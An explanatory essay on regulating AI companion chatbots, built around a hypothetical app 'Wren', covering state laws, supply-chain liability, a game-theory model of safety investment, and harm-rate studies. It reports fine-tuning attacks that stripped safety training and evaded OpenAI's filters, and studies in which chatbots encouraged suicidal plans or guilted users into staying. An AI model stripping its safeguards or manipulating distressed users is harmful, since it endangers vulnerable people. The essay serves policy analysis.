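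If a reasonable person would take Wren for a human, the company must tell users that Wren is artificial. The company must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish the details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must also say that Wren is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, it must report its crisis referrals to the state every year.

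Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If 1,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, Dovecote's company would owe at least $1 million. Early enforcement against chatbots has not depended on statutes like this one. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot, and Kentucky is not among the 12 states with a companion law.

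California has already replaced SB 243's duties to minors with Adam's Law, which requires operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), an app can mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. A website operator will probably need something like facial age estimation or an identity document, because the state's proposed regulations reject self-reported ages.

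If Dovecote admits children, its company must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, it must turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day. It must also take reasonable measures to stop Wren from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Nearly all of these requirements concern the persona, memory and interface, which Dovecote controls. If Dovecote excludes children instead, its company only needs to check ages and publish how it does so.

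The law requires independent audits from 2029, but exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. At the 2026 rate, a company that owned all 214 of Rijo's romantic and adult apps would be exempt unless it had other large businesses. The law's other duties apply to operators of any size. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

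The old duties to minors end when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new ones do not begin until July 1. Based on the text of the two statutes, neither set appears to apply during the six months in between.

### New York, Connecticut and the other states

New York's first companion law has applied since November 5, 2025. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems that a company designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalize later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator must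 tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours. The attorney general enforces the law. It has no separate rules for minors.

A second law, signed by Governor Hochul on October 28, 2026, is much stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". From January 1, 2027, operators may not offer 12 "unsafe" features unless they have confirmed by an approved method that the user is an adult. The features include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions, flattering the user, and encouraging secrecy. Another is using personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier, and removing that feature would disable most of Wren's memory. Only the attorney general can sue,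 for up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order the operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

Connecticut's law takes effect on the same day. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), usually known as SB 5, covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. An operator must use "evidence-based methods" to detect signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. If the user expresses such a risk again after a first referral, the next referral must follow clinical best practice. The operator must also stop the chatbot from claiming to be human.

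SB 5 adds protections for anyone the operator knows, or has reason to think, is a minor. The operator's measures to prevent romantic interaction and several manipulative techniques must at least meet industry standards. One such technique is simulating loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave, and Wren's dislike of goodbyes would be a clear example. The operator must also give minors and parents tools to manage screen time.

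Lawyers disagree about who can enforce the rules on minors. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, wrote that private individuals could sue. *SB 5 in Five*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, concludes that they cannot. The second reading fits the enacted text better, because the text says that the attorney general "solely" enforces these rules, although it omits the sentence expressly ruling out private suits that appears in the section on all users.

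| | California SB 243 | Adam's Law | New York, first law | New York, second law | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | Can meet social needs | Same as SB 243 | Simulates a relationship by design | Gives ongoing, adaptive responses | Can sustain a relationship |
| Who can sue | Injured people | Harmed children and public prosecutors | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
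| Exemption by size | None | From audits until 2032, below $500 million in revenue | None | None | None |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027; most duties July 1 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

SB 5 treats size differently in different sections. The section on frontier developers, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks, uses the familiar thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The rules on labeling AI-generated content apply only to systems with more than a million monthly users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The rules on AI companions have no size threshold.

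*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws passed before New York's second one. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine, including Connecticut's, take effect during 2027. All 12 require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. At least eight other state laws cover only mental health chatbots, so a therapy-style app may fall under a different law from Wren.

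### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU's newest use rule bans AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. The ban therefore binds both the company that sells a nudification app and the person who uploads a classmate's photograph to it.

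Providers of image tools must also build in safeguards that stop their products from making this material. If a small company builds a tool on an open-weight image model that has no filter, it must add one to offer the tool in the EU. The Commission has begun questioning app stores about how these apps reach users.

The AI Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification company with €2 million in turnover would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000, though it would also lose the right to sell its product.

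The ban came in the Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Parliament approved in June 2026. The package also gave companies more time to comply with the Act's rules on high-risk uses. The deadline moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

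Companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the delay makes little difference to Dovecote. The omission shows a weakness of use rules, which cover only the uses that lawmakers have thought to name. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 without an explicit ban on nudification and took two more years to add one. A legislature can avoid some of this delay by defining a product by its function, but then it has to decide how broad the definition should be.

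### Too broad or too narrow

While SB 243 was awaiting signature, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. A Spanish-tutoring chatbot that remembers a learner's family and asks about her weekend could arguably fit the definition by meeting a social need, even if its maker sees it as a set of grammar exercises.

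SB 243 puts little burden on a company it covers by mistake. The tutor's maker would need a suicide protocol and perhaps a notice, and a learner who says she wants to die should get a crisis line's number anyway. The objection is stronger against heavier duties. New York's second law bars chatbots from giving minors any output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. A homework helper that writes "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might break it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The attorney general can write regulations to settle this, but the law takes effect only two months after the governor signed it.

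Governor Newsom used a similar argument in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill. In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis reproduces, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but said he wanted an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people. The next year he signed Adam's Law, which lets children use AI companions under restrictions.

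Legislatures could also regulate conduct. In a discussion on Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, one participant calls the EU's use-based approach "ridiculously over-broad" and prefers rules on what people do with AI. A conduct rule could forbid any company from making a chatbot plead with a child to stay, without having to define a companion chatbot. Much of Adam's Law already works this way for the products it covers. But a ban on pleading would not require companies to prepare for suicidal messages. To require that, a legislature would still have to say which products need a protocol for responding to them.

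A narrow definition, by contrast, can miss general assistants, which people also confide in. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* recounts that Adam Raine, after whom California named its second law, died by suicide at 16 following many conversations with ChatGPT. New York's first law excludes any system that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could plausibly claim that exclusion even if a user talks to the assistant every night about loneliness.

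California's test depends on what a system can do, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example of what SB 243 would cover. New York's second law goes further, exempting research and customer service tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. The law firm Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* warns that many of Connecticut's companion rules may lead to age checks or major redesigns for general language models too. The newer definitions therefore appear to have largely closed this gap, while also covering more tutors and homework helpers. That wider coverage seems reasonable for a rule requiring a crisis referral but harder to defend for a ban on opinions.

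### Federal efforts to override state laws

The federal government could override state rules on how AI is used. President Trump issued an executive order intended to preempt or penalize burdensome state AI laws, and has warned states against regulating AI. According to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the order lacks the preemptive force of an act of Congress, but the uncertainty it creates might lead states to delay. So far the order has not stopped states from passing AI laws. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* dates Connecticut's SB 5 to May 27, 2026, and California and New York passed their stricter laws that autumn.

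Congress could override state laws, which the order cannot do. But that is a reason to doubt that any state AI law will last, whatever it regulates, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Protections for children may be safer than those for adults, because the order told officials drafting legislation for Congress not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. SB 243's suicide protocol covers users of any age, so a federal law that spared only child-safety rules might remove that protection for a 40-year-old who talks to Wren.

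### Many statutes for one small company

If Dovecote is available throughout the United States, its six employees have to follow the 12 state laws as well as the second laws in California and New York. Appenzeller and Perault argue that start-ups struggle with complex compliance rules, which take resources away from their products. That concern is fair here because a large company can spread its legal costs over far more users.

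Much of the work overlaps, however. Connecticut, Washington and Georgia require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects that some operators may use the shorter interval for everyone. Adam's Law accepts a risk assessment done under another state's law if it is similar enough. Eichen and Leong think largely the same age-estimation methods will satisfy California and Colorado. A company can also avoid most of the duties to minors by admitting only adults, but it then has to check every user's age, including that of adults who would rather not show a companion app their face or an identity document.

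Requirements for clinical skill are harder to meet than those a company can satisfy by copying a notice. Connecticut requires evidence-based detection, and Tobey and colleagues note that Oregon requires clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot should respond to someone who remains suicidal after a referral. Dovecote's staff could write a filter for the word "suicide", but it would miss a user who might say only that his sister can have the dog. The supplier is better placed to build a detector that recognizes the risk in that remark, because it has more data, more specialists and control of the model.

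Connecticut's companion rules nevertheless exempt a supplier to the extent that it does not "solely determine" how the model is used, its interface or the setting in which people encounter it. When Dovecote rents a model and turns it into Wren, the supplier determines none of these alone, so the whole duty falls on Dovecote's company, even if the model itself fails to recognize the message about the dog.

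## The case for dividing duties along the supply chain

Moving Connecticut's duty to detect suicidal users from Dovecote's company to its supplier wouldn't solve the problem either, because the supplier may not know the user's age, didn't write Wren's persona, and doesn't run the screen where a crisis line's number would appear. Supporters of a third view conclude that no company can prevent this kind of harm alone, so the law should require each to take the precautions it is best placed to take.

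### Many hands

Much of the theory comes from *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023). Scholars already used the term "many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for something many people made. Cobbe and colleagues add that the hands now often belong to separate companies linked by data flows, such as Dovecote and its supplier.

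No company in such a chain can see all of it. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of a company's view its "accountability horizon". Dovecote's staff know which supplier they pay but probably not where its training data came from, and the supplier may not know who talks to Wren. The chain can also cross borders, so a company may be able to do its part of the work in the country with the lightest rules.

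According to a review of the article in Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, most proposed rules assume that some company controls the system and can answer for it, but often no single company can legitimately do so. That goes too far for some of what Wren does. Dovecote's company decided that Wren should hate goodbyes, and it can be held responsible for that without a theory of supply chains. The theory is more useful for failures that neither company would have caused alone. For example, the supplier's model might recognize the remark about the dog under its default instructions but miss it while playing a 27-year-old painter.

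### What a small company can do to a model

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI ask how the law should treat companies that modify someone else's model. They define modification broadly, to include fine-tuning, prompting and "scaffolding", which is software that structures a model's reasoning or links several models together. They exclude companies that use a model without modifying it. Dovecote's company probably counts as a modifier even if it only calls an API, because its system prompt is meant to change how the model behaves.

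A modifier can increase risk by weakening a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers undid the safety training of open-weight models at low cost and kept most of the models' abilities. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it acted on harmful instructions, and got past the inspection of their training data and the filters on inputs and outputs.

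Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. One team found that this could happen even with common, harmless datasets. This is the most likely problem for Dovecote. A few thousand affectionate dialogues contain nothing dangerous, but a model trained on them might respond worse to a suicidal message than the original did, and the six employees wouldn't know unless they tested it.

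The other way to increase risk is to make the model more capable, for instance by teaching it to use a search engine or having it write several answers and pick the best. Fine-tuning of this kind typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Greater capability matters most for cyberattacks and weapons, but modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion have also made sexual deepfakes more realistic.

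Williams and colleagues concede that verified cases of a modification causing real harm are "surprisingly scarce". They say this is partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. They find it plausible that modified models produced some of the pornographic deepfakes in the news, but they don't know. Their case for acting therefore relies more on laboratory demonstrations than on recorded harms.

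### Why Williams and colleagues start with suppliers

The obvious response is to regulate the companies that modify models. A regulator could then act directly against Dovecote's company instead of waiting for its supplier to do so. Their duties could include registering with an authority, updating the supplier's documentation, testing the modified model, repairing weakened safeguards and reporting incidents.

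One difficulty is the number of companies. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organizations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of the year. A law would need a way to identify the risky companies. Headcount is easy to measure but has little to do with risk. A test based on whether a company has reason to think it created an unacceptable risk is more relevant, but many companies wouldn't know whether they met it.

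Williams and colleagues also warn that the cost of complying might drive some start-ups out of the market, and that others might ignore the law if they doubted anyone would check. If thousands of modifiers each had to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its setting, there might be too few experts to write and review them. A company with only API access might also be unable to find or fix a fault in the model.

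These are good reasons not to require safety cases from Dovecote. They are weaker reasons to oppose the duties in California's SB 243, because a company can display a crisis line's number without access to the model's weights, and an inspector can check that the number appears by downloading the app.

Williams and colleagues would start with suppliers, which are fewer and better funded than their customers. A law could require a supplier to test how customers might make its model dangerous and to leave a margin of safety for likely modifications. It could also require the supplier to vet customers, watch for prohibited fine-tuning, and refuse very large modifications or check them first. Many suppliers say they already do some of this, and a law would require the others to do it too.

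Supplier duties have their own drawbacks. The regulator still couldn't act directly against a company that made a harmful modification. A supplier might get around a ban by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning, unless the law held whoever controlled both companies responsible. Nervous suppliers might forbid useful modifications, or store chat logs for long periods to prove that they were monitoring use. A companion app's logs would contain some of the most private things its users write. Many of these duties are also impractical for open-weight models.

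Tort law, which lets injured people sue those who carelessly harmed them, would need no new regulator. Dovecote's company might find it hard to claim it was surprised by the harm, since it chose the use and could foresee the dangers. But a grieving family would have to show what went wrong inside a product it can't inspect, and prove that a company's carelessness caused the death. Legislators could ease this burden by telling courts to presume a company responsible unless it proves otherwise. Governments could also publish voluntary guidance, which courts might use to decide what counts as reasonable care.

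Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance in any case. Where a legislature regulates suppliers, they would also make suppliers responsible for foreseeable modifications. They would impose duties directly on modifiers only if serious harm continued. Even then, the duties would apply only if the law already regulated the original model, and only to modifiers that had knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had other reasons to believe their changes could have created an unacceptable risk. Those modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

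This plan makes sense for weapons and cyberattacks, where the most capable models matter most, but it would do little about Wren. If Dovecote runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that a frontier rule doesn't cover, the reserve duties can never apply. Even if they could, they wouldn't cover a company that weakened Wren's safeguards by accident, because it wouldn't have knowingly altered anything.

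The plan also relies on regulators noticing when harms come from modified models, and they may lack the records to do so. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes documentation of relationships between AI companies as still relatively underdeveloped. Williams and colleagues note that registration, one of the cheapest duties they discuss, would help regulators understand who is modifying models, so there seems to be reason to introduce it early rather than hold it in reserve.

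### A game between a supplier and a deployer

Even if Dovecote's company could meet a duty on its own, its supplier might respond by doing less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. Their players are a general-purpose producer and a "domain specialist" that adapts the product, here called the supplier and the deployer. Both can invest in the product's performance and its safety. The game runs in this order:

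1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the supplier's model, the finished product, or both.
2. The supplier builds the model to some level of performance and safety.
3. The deployer adds performance, safety or both.
4. The finished product earns revenue, and the companies divide it in a proportion they settled beforehand.

Either company can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

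The simplest version is in an earlier preprint, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), and involves only safety. Let *g* be the safety that the supplier builds in and *d* the safety that the deployer adds. Suppose the revenue equals the total, *g* + *d*, and the companies split it evenly. Each company's cost is the square of its own contribution, so every extra bit of safety costs more than the last. The profits are

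supplier: ½(*g* + *d*) − *g*²

deployer: ½(*g* + *d*) − *d*²

With no regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. For the supplier this happens when 2*g* = ½, so *g* = 0.25. Likewise, *d* = 0.25. The product's total safety is 0.50, and each company makes 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose a law requires the finished product to have safety of at least 0.45 but places no requirement on the supplier. The product already exceeds that level, but the supplier now knows that the deployer must reach 0.45 however little the supplier contributes. If the supplier contributes nothing, the deployer will add all 0.45 itself, because it still makes a profit of 0.225 − 0.2025 = 0.0225. The supplier still collects half the revenue, 0.225, at no cost. That is more than the 0.1875 it made before, so it stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 0.50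 to 0.45.

In this example, the supplier earns an amount equal to half the legal minimum even if it invests nothing, so it stops investing once the minimum passes 0.375. A minimum below that has no effect. One between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product up to a quarter less safe than it would be without regulation. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't do this, because it rules out anything less safe than that.

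The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Rule | Supplier adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Supplier's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| Product must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Supplier's model must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
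| Model must reach 0.5 and product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule on the deployer alone makes the product safer, but the supplier contributes only enough to keep the deployer from quitting, and the deployer does 71% of the safety work for no profit. Putting duties on both companies makes the product just as safe, and both earn more than they would with no law. If the product's required safety level rose above 2.0, at least one company would lose money however they divided the work, so they would abandon the product.

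The companies need a law to reach a result they both prefer because the deployer moves last. If the supplier puts in 0.5 and no law applies, the deployer does best by adding only 0.25, whatever it promised earlier. The supplier expects this and puts in less too. A law that binds both lets each rely on the other, which is why Laufer and colleagues call it a "commitment device".

They prove that every game with quadratic costs (built from squares, as above) has some weak rule that will backfire, provided both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. Letting the companies bargain over the revenue doesn't prevent this. In 49,686 simulated games, some rules backfired under each of three bargaining methods. The safety losses were modest and occurred under a narrow range of rules, while a wider range left both companies better off. Badly set duties on both companies can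 also backfire, but a duty on the supplier alone cannot.

### What the result depends on

The model relies on several assumptions:

- The supplier moves first, knows the rule and correctly predicts what the deployer will do.
- Safety is a single quantity, and either company can provide it.
- The deployer can add to the supplier's safety but can't reduce it.
- A safer product earns more, and the companies share the revenue in a set proportion.
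- Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.
- Companies obey the law or leave the market.

The experiments that Williams and colleagues cite contradict the assumption that a deployer can't make a model less safe. If Dovecote's fine-tuning can undo the supplier's safety work, a duty on the supplier alone is less reliable than the table suggests, and the case for some duty on Dovecote is stronger.

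The link between safety and revenue is also doubtful for companion apps. If Wren let people leave without complaint, it would probably be safer, but it might earn less. If safety brought in no revenue at all, neither company would spend anything on it without a law, so no rule could reduce that spending.

One company also can't always make up for the other's neglect. If the model Dovecote uses fails to recognize veiled suicidal remarks, a better age check won't fix that. If a law requires that specific ability, a supplier that stops providing it may lose Dovecote as a customer. It may also lose customers outside the companionship business, who use the same model and would notice if it got worse. Both points suggest that real suppliers have less room to slack off than the one in the game.

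Laufer and colleagues present their results as proof that such effects can arise, but warn against reading them as policy prescriptions. Laufer explains these effects to general readers in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article that compares a rule on deployers alone to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

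Connecticut's companion rules resemble this arrangement because they put duties on the operator and largely exempt the supplier. Whether they are weak in the game's sense depends on what the companies would have done anyway. Suppliers already train their models to respond to people who mention suicide. A law that an operator could satisfy by searching for the word "suicide" might well require less than that. Connecticut requires evidence-based detection, which probably goes further than what suppliers already do, so the more likely problem is the one in the table's third row, where the deployer carries most of the cost.

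### Passing information along the chain

A deployer can't do its share of the duties without knowing what it has bought. While the EU was still drafting the AI Act, Engler (2022), then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposed in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that suppliers be required to give customers the information they need. Engler argued that no supplier can guarantee that a language model will work well for everything customers do with it, from searching legal documents to grading essays.

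For high-risk uses such as hiring and medicine, Engler would go further and require suppliers to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. A company that has the model can test it with attacks, apply its own measures and remove parts of it. Some of these tests are impossible through an API, and suppliers charge by the amount of data, which discourages thorough testing.

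Engler doesn't want to divide responsibility, though. He thinks a deployer that has the model and its documentation can take full responsibility for the result, which would also simplify the government's job. That might suit a hospital group or a bank, but Dovecote's six employees would receive a file of billions of numbers that they might have neither the computers nor the training to examine. The supplier would also lose its ability to monitor the model or switch it off. Engler admits that his plan does nothing to prevent non-consensual pornography and probably makes it "mildly worse", because it encourages the spread of models.

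The EU adopted the milder part of this idea in the AI Act's documentation duty, which does not require suppliers to share the weights. Williams and colleagues suggest that suppliers also recommend tests for modified models, label versions clearly and warn customers whose changes seem to have increased risk. Deployers would report incidents to suppliers.

A good set of test messages would be more useful to Dovecote than the weights. Its staff could run a few hundred veiled suicidal remarks through Wren, with the persona and memory in place, and count how many it missed. They could repeat the test each time the supplier updated the model, or use it to compare suppliers. Such comparisons would also discourage the free-riding in the game, because a supplier that neglected safety could lose business to one that didn't. In return, Dovecote could tell the supplier which kinds of remark Wren missed,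 which the supplier might otherwise never learn.

### When each company blames the other

Suppose the user who said his sister could have the dog then kills himself. The supplier blames the persona's instruction to stay in character. Dovecote's company blames the model for missing the remark. Both may be partly right, and his family has to work out who is responsible. Critics of divided duties fear that this will be the usual result, and that nobody will be able to enforce the duty against any of the companies that share it.

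*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) traces this worry to a 1996 paper by Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, on how computers were eroding accountability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains how "accountability fragmentation" arises in AI supply chains. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or they may not realize that they have created a risk. The danger may also appear only when someone combines their products, as with Wren's persona and the supplier's model.

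*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by each company's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". This works best if legislators write separate duties for each company instead of one shared duty. If the law requires both companies to keep Wren's users safe, each can blame the other. Shifting blame is harder if the supplier must measure and publish how often its model misses suicidal remarks, and Dovecote must check ages and connect every alert to a crisis referral.

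Separate duties still leave a gap where the two products meet, because someone has to test the model while it is playing Wren. Only Dovecote's company is certain to have access to the whole product, so it makes sense to make that company responsible for the testing and to require the supplier to provide the tests and help fix any problems they reveal.

Another answer is to spare the family from having to work out who was careless. According to Jotwell, the problem of many hands has led some scholars to argue for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, or for enterprise liability, which places responsibility on the business as a whole. Either could make compensation easier to get. But a supplier that had to pay for harms it couldn't prevent might stop selling to small companion companies, including the careful ones.

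### Contracts that undo the division

However the law assigns the cost, the companies can shift it between themselves by contract. Williams and colleagues point out that a supplier's terms could include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses, which could favor either side. But a six-person company is likely to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers.

They even suggest, in a footnote, that a law could pair bans on risky modifications with contracts that make the modifier pay the supplier's fines. That is fair if Dovecote broke a clear rule and the supplier could not have known. As a general practice, it would defeat the purpose of dividing duties. A regulator might fine the supplier for a detector that doesn't work, but the supplier would pass the fine on to Dovecote and leave the detector unfixed. The result would be the same as in the game's deployer-only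 case, even though the statute put duties on both companies.

Such a clause binds only the two companies that signed it, so it doesn't stop a regulator from pursuing the supplier. It is also worth no more than Dovecote can pay. A legislature could void any term that makes a customer pay for the supplier's breach of its own duties, while allowing indemnities for things the customer controls, such as lying about an age check. The supplier could still recover the cost of a better detector by charging companion apps more. That seems acceptable, because each app would pay a little in advance, whereas under an indemnity one small company would have to pay after someone had died.

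## Are the harms concentrated in small companies?

How much any of these duties could achieve depends on how much harm comes from companies like Dovecote's. Frontier rules leave a large gap if small companies cause most of the harm to people who use AI for intimate purposes, and a smaller one if most of it comes from ChatGPT and a few other big services.

### Rate and share

A product's rate of harm is the number of people it harms per user. Its share of harm is the number of people it harms divided by the number that all products harm. An app with few users can therefore have a very high rate of harm while accounting for only a tiny share of the total.

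Suppose a general assistant with 1 billion users seriously harms one user in a million each year, and a companion app with 1 million users harms people at 20 times that rate. The yearly totals are

assistant: 1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 people

app: 1,000,000 × 20/1,000,000 = 20 people

The app causes 2% as much harm as the assistant. Fifty such apps would together cause as much harm as the assistant, with a twentieth of its users. More generally, if small apps together have a fraction *m* of the assistant's users and harm them at *k* times its rate, the apps' share of the combined harm is *km*/(1 + *km*). With *m* = 0.05, their share is half when *k* is 20 and a fifth when *k* is 5.

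A regulator with time for only one case should compare total harm. Cutting the assistant's harm by a tenth would spare 100 people, five times as many as shutting down the app. A legislature deciding whether to require age checks should compare harm per user, because the cost of checking ages rises with the number of users. If the checks worked equally well on both products, each check would prevent 20 times as much harm on the app as on the assistant.

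Both figures depend on whether people are counted by product or by model. If the app rents its model from the assistant's maker, the same 20 people count toward the app's total by product but toward the supplier's by model. Most of the available studies also compare companion apps with general assistants, and these product types correspond only roughly to size. Character.AI, which appears in many of the studies, was a large service before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

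### Companion apps and general assistants on the same prompts

The fairest comparisons give both kinds of product the same prompts. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants, chosen from the most visited. One researcher posed as a teenager in three situations adapted from medical training cases, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two pediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companions'. The assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, and the companions did so in 11%.

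Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 platforms where users create characters for others to talk to. They asked 5,000 questions about topics such as fraud, crime and manipulation, splitting the full set among 100 popular characters on each platform and again among 100 randomly chosen ones. The platforms gave unsafe answers 65% of the time on average, compared with 18% for ten general-purpose models. Even the safest platform gave unsafe answers more often than any of those models.

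Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. A language model played six people in suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model counted the chatbots' harmful behaviors, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging professional help. Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general assistants.

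| Study | What the testers sent | Measure | Companion or character apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | Three teenage health crises | Inappropriate responses | 78% | 17% |
| Wei and colleagues | 5,000 risky questions | Unsafe answers | 65% | 18% |
| Liao and colleagues | Suicidal crises over 20 turns | Harmful behaviors per conversation | 15.1 | 5.0 |

On these measures, the companion apps did three to five times as badly. That is a big difference, but much smaller than the factor of 20 in the invented example. If small apps caused harm at four times the large assistant's rate, they would need a quarter as many users to cause as much harm.

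The harms probably aren't concentrated in small companies. In the sample that Brewster and colleagues tested, the median general assistant received 152 million visits a month, about 85 times as many as the median companion, which received 1.8 million. The companions responded inappropriately 4.7 times as often. If teenagers in crisis made up the same proportion of visits to each, the typical assistant would still give about 18 times as many inappropriate responses as the typical companion (85 divided by 4.7).

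That assumption may understate the risk from companion apps. Dovecote advertises Wren to people who feel alone, and a larger proportion of them may be in crisis than of people who want help with a spreadsheet. But the proportion would have to be 18 times as high for the two typical products to have equal numbers of users in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Fifty apps with a million users each would have as many such users only if 2.4% of their users had these conversations.

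Use is also concentrated among a few AI companion companies. According to figures collected by Wei and colleagues, Character.AI and JanitorAI each had more than 100 million monthly visits and together accounted for at least 63% of visits to the 16 platforms. The smallest, Botify AI, had about half a million. If those proportions are typical, a rule that reached only the largest companion companies would cover most conversations with AI characters but would not protect the users of hundreds of small apps.

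Company size doesn't fully explain these results. Grok 4.3, a general assistant from a large company, averaged 12.0 harmful behaviors per conversation in the tests by Liao and colleagues, about the same as Replika. It usually recognized the crisis but still responded harmfully. When the simulated user had suicidal thoughts, 65% of Grok's conversations contained at least five harmful behaviors, and when the user had moved on to a plan, all of them did. GPT-5.5, by contrast, improved when the danger became explicit. The difference between Grok and Claude Sonnet 5, which averaged 1.4, was larger than the average difference between companions and assistants.

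The test's personas were Singaporean and often wrote in Singlish, which some models may have handled badly. Six experts checked the definitions of harmful behavior, but a single OpenAI model applied them, and an OpenAI product was among the safest. The gap between the best and worst products is probably too wide for these problems to explain, but the exact ranking is less reliable.

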